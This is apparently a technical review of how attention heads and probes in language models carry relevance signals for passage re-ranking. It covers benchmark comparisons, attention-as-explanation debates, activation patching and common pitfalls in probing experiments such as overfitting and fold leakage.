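On LongMemEval, recall at 5 is the share of relevant chat exchanges that a method ranks in its top five. The selected heads of Llama 3.1 8B reached 85.6%, compared with 78.2% for all heads and 63.9% for Stella, an embedding model. Another comparison in the paper gives 73.2% for all heads. For BEIR, Zhang and colleagues selected heads using 128 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With passages in BM25's order, the selected heads averaged 49.7 over 11 datasets, compared with 48.5 for all heads and 38.4 for BM25. The selection depended little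 on which questions were used. Three separate sets of 128 questions shared at least 51 of their top 64 heads.

Adding up the attention from all heads worked worse in a larger model. In Llama 3.1 70B, recall on LongMemEval fell to 45.6% with all heads, compared with 77.5% with the selected ones. On BEIR, the selected heads averaged 50.1. A version of RankGPT that sorts the list by repeatedly ranking small groups of passages averaged 51.9, but it needed more than 200 rounds of text generation.

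### Choosing heads by contrast

QRscore does not count attention to irrelevant passages, so it can give high scores to heads that don't separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Suppose one head gives a relevant passage 0.30 of its attention and an irrelevant passage 0.50, while another head gives them 0.20 and 0.05. The first head scores higher, even though it ranks the irrelevant passage above the relevant one.

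Tran and colleagues fix this with the softmax from contrastive training. If s⁺ is a head's attention to the relevant passage and the s⁻ are its attention to the irrelevant ones, the head's score is

e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))

With τ = 0.1, the head that attends more to the irrelevant passage scores 0.12 and the other scores 0.82. Tran and colleagues averaged this score over 1,000 questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 similar but irrelevant ones, and kept eight heads per model. In Llama 3.1 8B, three of the eight were also among the top eight by QRscore, and none was among the top eight copying heads.

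Across 15 BEIR datasets, the contrastive heads averaged 52.1, compared with 51.3 for the query-focused heads and 50.2 for all heads. But in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) found the reverse on 11 BEIR datasets, with 47.5 for contrastive heads and 50.0 for query-focused ones. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the relevant passage takes some reasoning, the contrastive heads did better in their tests too (19.5 against 18.1). The two BEIR comparisons used different datasets and differed in the number and source of the passages, so neither shows which criterion is better in general.

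### Relevance in the middle layers

Another approach is to select whole layers. In *Where Relevance Emerges*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ranked passages using one layer at a time. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. The best contrastive heads are also mostly in the middle layers.

Four layers were enough for most models. On nine BEIR datasets, layers 15 to 18 of Llama 3.1 8B (counting from 0) averaged 48.3, compared with 48.1 for all 32. Qwen3 8B improved more, from 44.7 to 47.1, but the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, did slightly worse with four layers. Since the model doesn't need to run past the last layer used, scoring took at least 30.8% less time.

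On BRIGHT, *Where Relevance Emerges* reports that Llama averaged 20.9 using the best layer for each dataset, slightly above the 20.5 of a 14-billion-parameter model trained for re-ranking. But the best layer was chosen by its score on each dataset's own test questions, so someone with a new set of questions wouldn't know which layer to use. With all layers, Llama averaged 17.5.

### Choosing heads for each question

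The best heads may also vary from question to question. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads* describes a small router that takes the question's hidden states and chooses heads from a pool of 64. To create training labels, the researchers searched separately for each training question to find a set of up to eight heads that ranked the passages best. On BEIR, the router scored 50.5, only half a point higher than the fixed query-focused heads.

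A larger improvement came from correcting the attention weights themselves. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ReAttn*, note that attention favours passages that share words with the question, even if they are irrelevant. When a passage token also occurs in the question, they multiply its score by

w = log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)] / log(N + 1)

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the token. With 99 passages, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of 0, and one that occurs in nine gets 0.5. The method also lowers the score of a passage if its attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

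The table compares these methods for Llama 3.1 8B on the same 11 BEIR datasets, using the results in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads* and *ReAttn*.

| Method | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 38.4 |
| RankGPT, sorting small groups | 46.3 |
| Contrastive heads | 47.5 |
| All heads | 48.5 |
| Query-focused heads | 50.0 |
| Heads chosen for each question | 50.5 |
| Query-focused heads, corrected for shared words and concentration | 50.9 |

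The gains over BM25 are large partly because BM25 is weak. Tran and colleagues re-ranked results from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a recent embedding model that averaged 55.4 on 15 BEIR datasets before re-ranking. Contrastive heads raised the average only to 56.0, while query-focused heads lowered it to 54.9 and all heads together lowered it to 53.3. Attention in an unmodified model carries information about relevance, but it adds little to the results of a good embedding search.

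### Training the attention

Recent methods get better results by training the model's attention to rank passages. In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that passages in the middle of a long list receive nearly identical scores. They trained selected attention heads to make fine distinctions, using pairs of passages whose relevance grades differed by one level. With only 211 training questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.7 on 11 datasets, compared with 44.9 for RankGPT and 44.7 for query-focused heads without this training.

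*Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) scores each passage by the attention it receives from generated reasoning instead of from the question, because a question may not mention the facts that connect it to the right passage. One copy of the model reads the passages and the question and writes the reasoning. Another copy reads all of this, and the method uses the attention from just two of its heads. After joint training on 38,000 questions, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 82.2 on nine question-answering and memory benchmarks, 3.1 points above a trained re-ranker based on query-focused heads and 12.0 above the ranking of the large embedding model that supplied the passages.

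*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) applies similar training to models that also take images, and ranks a document's pages by the attention from the question to each page's image. It still subtracts the score obtained with an uninformative question.

These are better search tools, but their scores are weaker evidence of whether ordinary attention reflects relevance, because training may create the pattern the methods measure. In *Re3Rank*, the written reasoning may also name the right passage's subject, which makes the passage much easier for an attention head to find.

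### Is it more than shared words?

An example from Chen and colleagues suggests that attention does more than match keywords. The question asks for the spouse of "a leading speaker against slavery and publisher of an antislavery newspaper". One passage says that Frederick Douglass published such a newspaper, and another says that Helen Pitts Douglass was his second wife. Douglass's name does not appear in the question, but it received above-average scores in both passages.

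Both passages contain the name "Douglass," which may have helped. If the model reads the newspaper passage first, the hidden states at "Douglass" in the other passage can include information about the newspaper before the question appears. Scoring the passages in separate prompts would show how much of the effect depends on reading them together.

The method did poorly on DBPedia-Entity, a search test about named things. With Llama, it scored 35.3, compared with 41.4 for RankGPT. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to irrelevant passages that repeat the words of the query.

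### Does attention separate support from refutation?

FEVER and SciFact contain claims to check, and according to Chen and colleagues, a passage counts as relevant in both datasets if it either supports or contradicts the claim. An attention-based method could therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing passages that support a claim from those that refute it.

One FEVER claim is that Krzysztof Kieslowski originally directed "Night of the Living Dead". The passage about the film refutes this by naming George A. Romero as the director. In-context re-ranking ranked this passage first, with strong attention on Romero's name, while BM25 ranked it 11th and RankGPT 28th. Both BM25 and RankGPT ranked it below a passage about a different film that Kieslowski did direct. The paper's table marks the Romero passage "True" in the "Support" column, which means only that the passage is relevant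 evidence.

In Chen and colleagues' tests with Llama, in-context re-ranking beat RankGPT by 26 points on FEVER claims that the evidence contradicts, but by only 9 points on claims that it supports. On SciFact, the gains were 15 and 5 points. Chen and colleagues note that refuting evidence usually shares fewer words with the claim, so RankGPT may have had more room for improvement on contradicted claims. The larger gains on these claims therefore don't show that refuting passages get more attention than supporting ones.

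Using only selected attention heads did not clearly help on FEVER. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 87.1 with all heads and 86.3 with only the query-focused heads, although the query-focused heads did better on average across BEIR. Tran and colleagues also got their best FEVER result for this model with all heads. One possible reason is that both papers selected heads on Natural Questions, where the relevant passage answers a question rather than supporting or refuting a claim, as in FEVER. The differences are small, though, and testing this explanation would require separate scores for supported and refuted claims.

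Attention also depends partly on which kind of evidence the prompt requests. On ArguAna, where the correct results are counterarguments, Tran and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for "counter-arguments" instead of relevant information. Llama's score rose from 42.5 to 50.2 with all heads and from 55.0 to 57.1 with the contrastive heads. But ArguAna doesn't test whether a counterargument ranks above an equally relevant argument for the same side.

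A direct test would put two passages in the same prompt, one supporting a claim and one refuting it, matched for length and word overlap with the claim. The prompt would ask for supporting evidence in one run and refuting evidence in another, and both runs would be repeated with the passages swapped to cancel the effect of position. If attention can distinguish support from refutation, the passage with the higher attention score should change with the request.

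Attention weights are never negative, but a combination of heads might still separate supporting passages from refuting ones. If some heads attended more to supporting passages and others to refuting ones, a program could subtract one group's weights from the other's. *Jevidence* (2026) shows that subtracting heads can help with a related task, locating the evidence for a model's decision. It learns a weight for every head, and in eight models, negative weights made up 43% to 47% of the total absolute weight. This suggests that some heads attend away from the evidence, but it doesn't show that any head attends more to supporting passages than to refuting ones, or the reverse.

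An older experiment suggests that attention heads may differ in their outputs rather than in their attention weights. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied prompts that state something false, after which the model can complete a sentence with either the false word or the fact it learned in training. It reports that a few heads strongly favoured the false word and two strongly favoured the fact, yet all of them attended mainly to the false word. The two that favoured the fact did so by lowering the false word's score. The attention weights showed which word these heads acted on, but telling whether they promoted or suppressed it required looking at their outputs.

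## Does the model's answer depend on the relevance signals found inside it?

Researchers can rank passages by relevance using attention weights, but the model's answer might depend on other things. To find out, they have to change something inside the model, or remove part of the text, and see whether the answer changes.

### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over this question began with older models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied classifiers that read a text word by word in both directions, so the hidden state h_t at each word can draw on the whole text. A single attention layer then computes a weight α_t for each word and passes the sum Σ α_t h_t to the output layer. Many papers had displayed such weights as heat maps, implying that the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction.

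If attention weights showed how important each word is to the model's answer, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with the effect of deleting each word and with the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in a word's input. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On SNLI, where the model uses the hypothesis to assign weights to the words of the premise, τ averaged 0.36 to 0.44. In a simpler model, where each hidden state depended on a single word, attention agreed much better with the gradient (0.53 to 0.59).

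Changing the attention weights often didn't change the prediction. In one negative film review, most of the attention fell on "waste". Moving that attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006. This is probably because the hidden state at "was" also contained information about the rest of the review. If all the hidden states were identical, their weighted sum would be the same whatever the weights.

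Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Their reply included four tests:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets this barely affected the F1 score (0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets can't show whether attention explains anything.
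- They retrained the model from different random starting values, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- They trained a second model to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible. It could often do so, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found for single texts.
- They gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context, to see whether they helped it.

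The table shows F1 scores from the last test. Two of the datasets contain hospital records, and SST and IMDb contain film reviews.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

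The original weights contain information about which words matter, since another model can benefit from them. But this doesn't show that they faithfully explain how the original model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one, which only has to make sense to a reader. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose.

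Jain and Wallace's main warning also applies to current models. After a few layers, the hidden state at one token contains information from many earlier tokens, so attention to a position isn't the same as attention to the word there. Their experiments apply less directly, because the models they tested had a single attention layer just before the output, while a current model has hundreds of heads and passes their outputs through further layers.

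### Predicting what happens when text is removed

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence by removal. A sentence influenced an answer if deleting the sentence makes that answer less probable. Measuring this directly takes many runs of the model for every answer, so they train a method called AT2 to predict it from attention. They delete random parts of the context in a set of training examples, record how probable the original answer remains, and learn one coefficient θ_h per head. The score of a source s, such as a sentence, is then

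score(s) = Σ_heads θ_h · a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention that the answer's tokens pay to s in head h. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reports the shortest field goal by a certain kicker. A head in layer 19 attends to all three of his distances, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. An average over heads mixes the useful one with the others, whereas AT2 can learn to rely on it.

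AT2 predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every new answer, even where plain averages of attention were quite inaccurate. Removing context that AT2 scored as unimportant also improved answers on HotpotQA. AT2 was trained on the model's own behaviour, whereas researchers chose the query-focused heads using people's judgements of relevance. The model's behaviour can differ from those judgements, because the model may ignore a relevant passage or be misled by an irrelevant one.

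The scores are also additive, so they fit redundant evidence poorly. If two passages both state the answer, deleting either one alone may change nothing, while deleting both changes a lot. No pair of additive scores can represent this.

Attention can predict the effect of deleting text, but increasing the attention a text gets may not increase its influence. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax. Attention to nearby tokens of these kinds rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve overall. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did help, which suggests that such tokens matter more for what their hidden states contain than for how much attention they get. However, the models had at most 3.2 billion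 parameters, and the result might be different for attention to a relevant passage.

### Patching from a relevant document to an irrelevant one

Liu and colleagues used activation patching to study relevance in Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each of 100 queries from the search dataset MS MARCO with a relevant document and an irrelevant one. The irrelevant document came from the top 100 results of a keyword search, so it usually shared words with the query. They cut both documents to the same length so that token positions would match, and asked the model whether the document answered the query. The clean run used the relevant document, and the corrupted run used the irrelevant one. The patched run repeated the corrupted run with one component's output copied from the clean run.

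In each run, they computed the logit difference LD, the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". The indirect effect of the component is

IE = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 0.1 in the patched run. The indirect effect is then (0.1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.35, so patching the component restored about a third of the difference. Liu and colleagues found the same indirect effect for the attention output of layer 15 at the last token.

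In early layers, the largest effects were at the document's tokens, mostly in the feed-forward steps. In middle layers, they were at the tokens of the query and the instruction, and attention mattered more. From about layer 15, the effects at all these tokens approached zero and those at the last token grew. Liu and colleagues interpret these as three stages, in which the model reads the texts, relates them to each other and to the task, and then produces the answer. They found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on another dataset, and in prompts that asked which of two documents was more relevant.

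The early effects are the least informative. A feed-forward output in the first layer depends mainly on the word at that position, so copying these outputs for a whole document comes close to replacing the irrelevant document with the relevant one, which would be expected to change the answer. The middle layers are more informative because the query comes after the document and has the same words in both runs, so any difference at the query tokens must come from the document.

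Single heads had only weak effects there. The strongest, such as head 11 in layer 8, reached about 0.1. Liu and colleagues also tried copying only the attention weights from the query to the document. Heads with large effects in this test also tended to have large effects when the whole output was copied (correlations of 0.65 and 0.82 for the two kinds of prompt). But the copied weights are hard to interpret, because a weight that pointed to the answer in the relevant document now points to whatever word has the same position in the irrelevant one.

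### Removing the heads

To test whether the model depends on these heads, Liu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with an average. For relevance judgements, they averaged over a relevant and an irrelevant document for the same query, so each head kept its typical output but that output no longer differed between the two documents. They did this to the 20 heads with the largest effects at each of four positions, then to all 80 together.

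| Heads removed | Relevance judgements (F1) | Re-ranking (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 at random | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| top 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| all four groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Without the 80 chosen heads, which are less than a tenth of the total, the model's relevance judgements were no better than guessing. Its re-ranking scored 0.51, the same as the keyword search that had supplied the documents. The comparison with random heads shows that the damage depended on which heads were removed.

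Most of the damage came from removing heads at the last token, and at least one of these heads seems to control the answer's wording. When Liu and colleagues passed the output of head 1 in layer 31 through the model's output matrix, "yes" or "no" consistently got the highest score. Removing such a head might harm any yes-or-no answer, including the answer to "Is Paris in France?" Testing the model on questions unrelated to relevance would separate heads that carry relevance from heads that produce the yes-or-no answer.

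The 20 query heads are more likely to carry relevance information, and removing them lowered F1 by 0.10. Removing the document heads had little effect, perhaps because other components hold the same information. The model's judgement therefore seems to depend partly on relevance information at the query's tokens, but this information is spread over many components.

### Does a role description change relevance or only the answer?

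Changing how the prompt describes the model can change its judgement of the same query and document. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) began each prompt by describing a search assistant. They varied an adjective ("capable" or "unreliable"), an adverb for how it ranks passages ("accurately" or "wrongly") and a modal verb, which gave 300 positive and 300 negative descriptions. The NDCG@10 of Llama 3.1 8B on one TREC dataset ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 across the negative descriptions. Scores varied much less across the positive descriptions.

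The activation patching experiment used a positive description in the clean run and a negative one in the corrupted run, with the same query and document in both. Copying the residual stream at the description's tokens in early layers, or at the last token in late layers, restored the original answer. Copying it at the instruction's tokens in middle layers had a moderate effect, and copying it at the document's or query's tokens had almost none.

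In that last result, the description came before the document and the query, so it could influence all of their hidden states, but little of its effect on the answer passed through them. A simple interpretation is that the model computes relevance in much the same way under either description and then uses the result differently when answering. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' propositional probes stayed accurate when the prompt instructed the model to give the opposite answer.

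Patching doesn't prove this interpretation, because the document's hidden states could differ between the two runs without affecting the answer. One could check by training a relevance probe at the query's tokens under positive descriptions and testing it under negative ones. Reversing the worst-scoring rankings would also help. If a ranking that scored near 0.094 became good when reversed, the model must have used relevance to produce it.

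Adverbs had the largest effect of the three kinds of words, followed by adjectives. This makes sense if the model treats "wrongly" as an instruction. A relevance score that depends on the model's "yes" or "no" can therefore change with the prompt even if the information it draws on stays the same.

### Recovering the steps of an argument from attention

A conclusion often depends on several statements together. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) used a method called MechanisticProbe to try to recover from attention which statements a model needs and how they combine. The method represents an argument as a tree that includes only the statements the argument uses. For example, the fact "Bob is kind" might be at the bottom, with the rule "Kind people are happy" one step above it.

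The attention matrix is far too large for a simple probe. With 32 layers, 32 heads and 100 tokens, LLaMA 7B has 32 × 32 × 100², or about 10 million, attention weights. Hou and colleagues reduced the number in several steps:

- Keeping only the weights from the last token, which predicts the answer, leaves 102,400.
- Averaging over the heads in each layer leaves 3,200.
- For LLaMA, they treated each statement as a unit, averaging over its tokens and taking the maximum over the question's tokens. With eight statements and the question, that leaves 32 × 9 = 288.
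- They also dropped layers that LLaMA didn't need for the task, which leaves 171 for one of the datasets.

The probe then classifies each statement as useful or not, and classifies the useful ones by their height in the tree. Both steps use nearest neighbours, which means that a new case gets the label most common among the labelled cases whose attention is most similar. To correct for what such a classifier can do with meaningless attention, Hou and colleagues compared its F1 with the F1 it achieved on a model with random weights:

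score = (F1 − F1_random) / (1 − F1_random)

If F1 is 0.85 and the random model gives 0.50, the score is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random model's.

They tested LLaMA on ProofWriter, where the model has to decide whether a claim follows from a set of facts and rules. These are the results for one-step arguments, with four worked examples in the prompt and all numbers out of 100:

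| Statements supplied | LLaMA's accuracy | Score for usefulness | Score for height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 83.8 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 77.9 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |

With 24 statements, the probe barely distinguished the useful ones from the rest, although LLaMA still usually answered correctly. Averaging over attention heads may have hidden the few that attended to the useful statements. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the probe identified the useful statements almost perfectly (97.5), but LLaMA answered only 56% of the questions correctly.

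The height scores may be less impressive than they look, because in a one-step argument the two levels could be just a fact and a rule. A probe could get the height right if the model attends differently to sentences that begin with "if", whether or not it combines the rule with the fact. A stricter test would use arguments in which several rules apply one after another, so that the form of a sentence alone doesn't reveal its place in the order.

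The height score was nevertheless related to performance. Across 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems each, Hou and colleagues found that accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score but only 0.27 with the usefulness score. They also added to one useless statement in each problem that it was false, which shouldn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high. Harder problems may explain part of this, since both accuracy and the height score were lower when there were more statements.

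The only causal test used a simpler task, in which GPT-2 was trained further to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. Some attention heads focused on numbers of a particular rank, and others on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank greatly reduced accuracy, whereas removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference. For this task, then, the model's answer depends on attention to the right items. The experiment doesn't establish the same for the arguments in ProofWriter or ARC.

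### Telling helpful context from misleading context

A passage may mislead a model that draws on it. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, gave models trivia questions with a correct passage, an irrelevant one, or an incorrect one in which another model had replaced the right answer. Llama 3 8B answered 71% correctly without a passage, 89% with the correct passage, 58% with the irrelevant one and 36% with the incorrect one.

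They define the benefit of a context C for a question Q with right answer y as

gain = log P(y | Q, C) − log P(y | Q)

This is the probabilistic test of support applied to the model's own probabilities, with a positive gain for a helpful passage. But someone who needs to check a passage doesn't know the right answer, so the study also tried an estimate that doesn't require it:

estimate = ECS − λ · PKS

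The external context score (ECS) is the cosine similarity between the final hidden state of an answer token and the average vector of the passage tokens that get the most attention. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the feed-forward steps change the prediction, as a sign of how much the model draws on memory. The constant λ puts the two scores on the same scale.

For the same question, the estimate was higher with the correct passage than with the incorrect one in 79.2% of cases, averaged over four models, and higher than with the irrelevant one in 84.3%. Guessing would give 50%. These shares resemble an AUC but only compare passages for the same question, so they don't test whether one threshold works across questions, which a user with a single passage would need.

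The study's AUC figures are for a different task, predicting whether the model's answer is right when it has no passage. On the trivia questions, classifiers using the hidden states of the best layer reached 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the model. Classifiers using features of the predictions that each layer would make through the output matrix reached 0.75 to 0.85.

The estimate may also reflect whether a passage agrees with the model's memory rather than whether it is correct. Edited passages often contradict that memory and correct ones often agree with it, so a signal for conflict would separate them without showing which is right. Testing on questions that the model answers wrongly from memory would distinguish the two explanations, because the correct passage then contradicts its memory.

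If the internal signal reflects the quality of the passage, the models make poor use of it. All six models in the study answered far fewer questions correctly when given the incorrect passage than when given no passage.

### The right value is present but the model doesn't use it

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* isolates this kind of failure in an artificial task. A prompt assigns "apple" to one key and, after some filler text, "banana" to another. After more filler, it asks for the first key's value. The filler repeats "banana" several times. With 256 filler tokens in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B got only 20% of the answers right. In about two thirds of its errors, it gave another word from the list of roughly 50 possible values.

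The last-layer probe's accuracy of 0.739, mentioned earlier, was measured on these errors. The same kind of probe at a middle layer had an accuracy of only 0.083, so the value seems to reach the end of the prompt late in the network. With 512 filler tokens, the last-layer probe's accuracy fell to 0.390.

The paper's chance level of about 2% assumes a guess among all 50 values, but a stricter baseline of 50% is more useful here. A hidden state might contain both "apple" and "banana" without any sign of which belongs to the first key, and a probe that picked one of the two at random would be right half the time. The probe's accuracy of 0.739 beats this baseline, which is good evidence that the state also encodes which key the value belongs to, while its accuracy of 0.390 falls below it. In a second task, the prompt gave one key three values in turn and asked for the first. The probe's accuracy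 of 0.354 was close to the one in three expected from picking among those values at random.

Activation patching gave some evidence of where the failure occurs. The researchers paired each failing prompt with one that had the same keys and values but random filler, and copied outputs from the second run into the first. Copying certain late attention outputs moved the answer back towards the right value, by up to 36% of the difference between the runs in Gemma-2-2B. Copying some late feed-forward outputs moved it further away, and the paper concludes that these steps corrupt the answer. But this means the failing run's own feed-forward outputs favoured the right value more than their replacements did, so they don't explain why one run failed and the other succeeded.

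In Gemma-2-2B, on the task with three values, removing one head in layer 25 strengthened the correct value relative to its competitor, while removing one in layer 22 weakened it. A relevance score based on the layer 22 head could look good even when the layer 25 head determined the answer.

Repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens nearly eliminated the errors in some settings. With 1,024 filler tokens in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This shows that the model can do the task when the value is nearby, but not that it used the original statement any better. The effect was weaker in a more natural task based on notes. At the longest distance, repetition raised accuracy from 43% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82% to 100% for Gemma-2-9B.

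## How can a probing experiment give a false result?

An unreviewed forum post, which the site rejected, reports two opposite results from a small experiment on relevance in Pythia-160m, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. Each prompt combined a problem with a description that either fitted the problem or belonged to a different one. A linear probe used the hidden state at the end of the description to distinguish the two cases. With 40 samples and no separate test data, its AUC was about 0.85. The author then used 126 samples and five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. The AUC fell to between 0.07 and 0.23, depending on the layer, and the author concluded that the model has no linear relevance feature.

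Neither result is good evidence about relevance. The first probably comes from overfitting, and the second probably comes from a fault in the design.

### More weights than examples

Suppose a probe is trained on 30 examples, each with a hidden state h of 768 numbers and a label y of +1 or −1. The probe fits them perfectly if its weights w satisfy w·h = y for every example, which gives 30 equations with 768 unknowns. Unless one of the hidden states is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any labels, including random ones.

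*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) uses an explicit solution in a proof. For each example i, there is a vector uᵢ whose dot product is 1 with that example and 0 with all the others. The weights

w = y₁u₁ + y₂u₂ + … + y₃₀u₃₀

then give every example its own label. With h₁ = (1, 0, 1) and h₂ = (0, 1, 1), for instance, u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 0) will do. The labels +1 and −1 give w = (1, −1, 0), and swapping the labels gives w = (−1, 1, 0), which fits just as well.

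Thomas Cover proved a theorem in 1965 which implies that a probe with 768 weights and a constant can separate any labelling of up to 769 points, and half of all labellings of 1,538 points, provided the points have no special alignment. Thirty examples are far below the limit of 769. Perfect training scores are also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to small training sets from six datasets at each of 28 layers, and the classifiers made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases.

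Testing the probe on examples it was not trained on addresses this problem. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 hidden states from each of three vision-language models. Under cross-validation, the probes' balanced accuracy averaged 0.48 to 0.49, and no layer exceeded 0.53. The same kind of probe distinguished real images from noise with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99.

### Surface cues

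A probe can also do well on new examples by detecting their length, vocabulary or template. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how far such cues go by training classifiers on the text alone, using short sequences of words and letters. Their score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the probe's share of the range between them is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

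For most of Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, the floor is close to chance. But it is 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" statements, probably because a statement that starts with a big number and continues with "is larger than" is usually true. A probe's score of 0.99 on these statements is therefore almost no evidence that it detects truth.

Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because the same cues rarely work there. When Garg trained the text classifier on both sets of number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49. Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.97, so with a ceiling of 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

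Garg also examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's hidden states with 94% to 98% accuracy. Predictions from the wording alone were 92% to 98% accurate, because the conversations came from models playing users with these attributes and the text was full of clues. Garg points out that the chat model may still represent its user, but these conversations can't be used to tell whether it does.

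For contradiction or relevance, the baseline text classifier should use both texts, including how many words they share. A hypothesis-only classifier uses just one of them. A low baseline score doesn't prove that a probe detects meaning, since a better text classifier might score higher.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Cross-validation fails if the test examples are near-copies of training examples. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control in which a probe had to distinguish two models trained on random portions of the same kind of data. The probe should have found little difference between them, but its AUC was close to 1. Short or formulaic answers had produced identical averaged hidden states, and ordinary cross-validation had put some copies in the training folds and others in the test fold.

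Paraphrases can leak in the same way. Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all versions of an example in the same fold, as in Lee's Gemma study.

Grouping doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect errors in written reasoning and compared ordinary folds with folds that kept all variants of a problem together. Across five models, the AUCs differed by at most 0.003. Ungrouped results are therefore worth checking for leakage, but they aren't automatically wrong.

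### Scores far below chance

Copies of a hidden state push the AUC towards 1 if they have the same label and towards 0 if they have opposite labels. Suppose a passage about volcanoes comes before a question about lava in one prompt and before a question about taxes in another. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at the end of the passage is the same in both prompts, but the label is "relevant" in the first and "irrelevant" in the second.

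If the relevant copy is in the test fold and the irrelevant one is in the training data, the probe has learned to give this exact vector a low score. If the copies are swapped, it has learned to give the vector a high score. A probe that memorises its training data well will therefore rank nearly all the relevant test cases below the irrelevant ones.

This likely explains the Pythia result, but it is unconfirmed. In the post's experiment, the description comes before the problem and the probe reads the state at the end of the description. A description that fits one problem could easily serve as the wrong description for another. If the explanation is right, rerunning the experiment with all copies of a description in the same fold should bring the AUC back to about 0.5.

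Another odd result fits this explanation. The author also trained a probe to tell real descriptions from random tokens, which it did almost perfectly, and compared its direction with that of the relevance probe. The cosine was exactly 0 for every pair of layers. Unrelated directions with 768 numbers typically have cosines of around 0.04 in size, so exact zeros suggest that the relevance probe's weights were all zero. Logistic regression would produce such weights if every vector had both labels equally often. With z = w·h + b, the two copies of a vector add

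log(1 + e^(−z)) + log(1 + e^z)

to the loss, which is smallest at z = 0. When trained on all the data, the probe would therefore do best by ignoring the hidden state and giving every description a probability of 0.5.

If the description did come first, grouped folds would correct the score, but the experiment would still be uninformative because the causal mask prevents the later problem from affecting the hidden state that the probe reads.

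Scores below chance have other causes too. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on brain imaging, describes a classifier that always predicts the more common label in its training data. With ten examples of each label, leaving out one positive example for testing leaves nine positives and ten negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative". Leaving out a negative example makes it predict "positive", so every prediction is wrong and the accuracy is 0%.

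A relation that depends on a match can also produce such scores:

| Passage | Question | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| volcanoes | volcanoes | yes |
| volcanoes | taxes | no |
| taxes | volcanoes | no |
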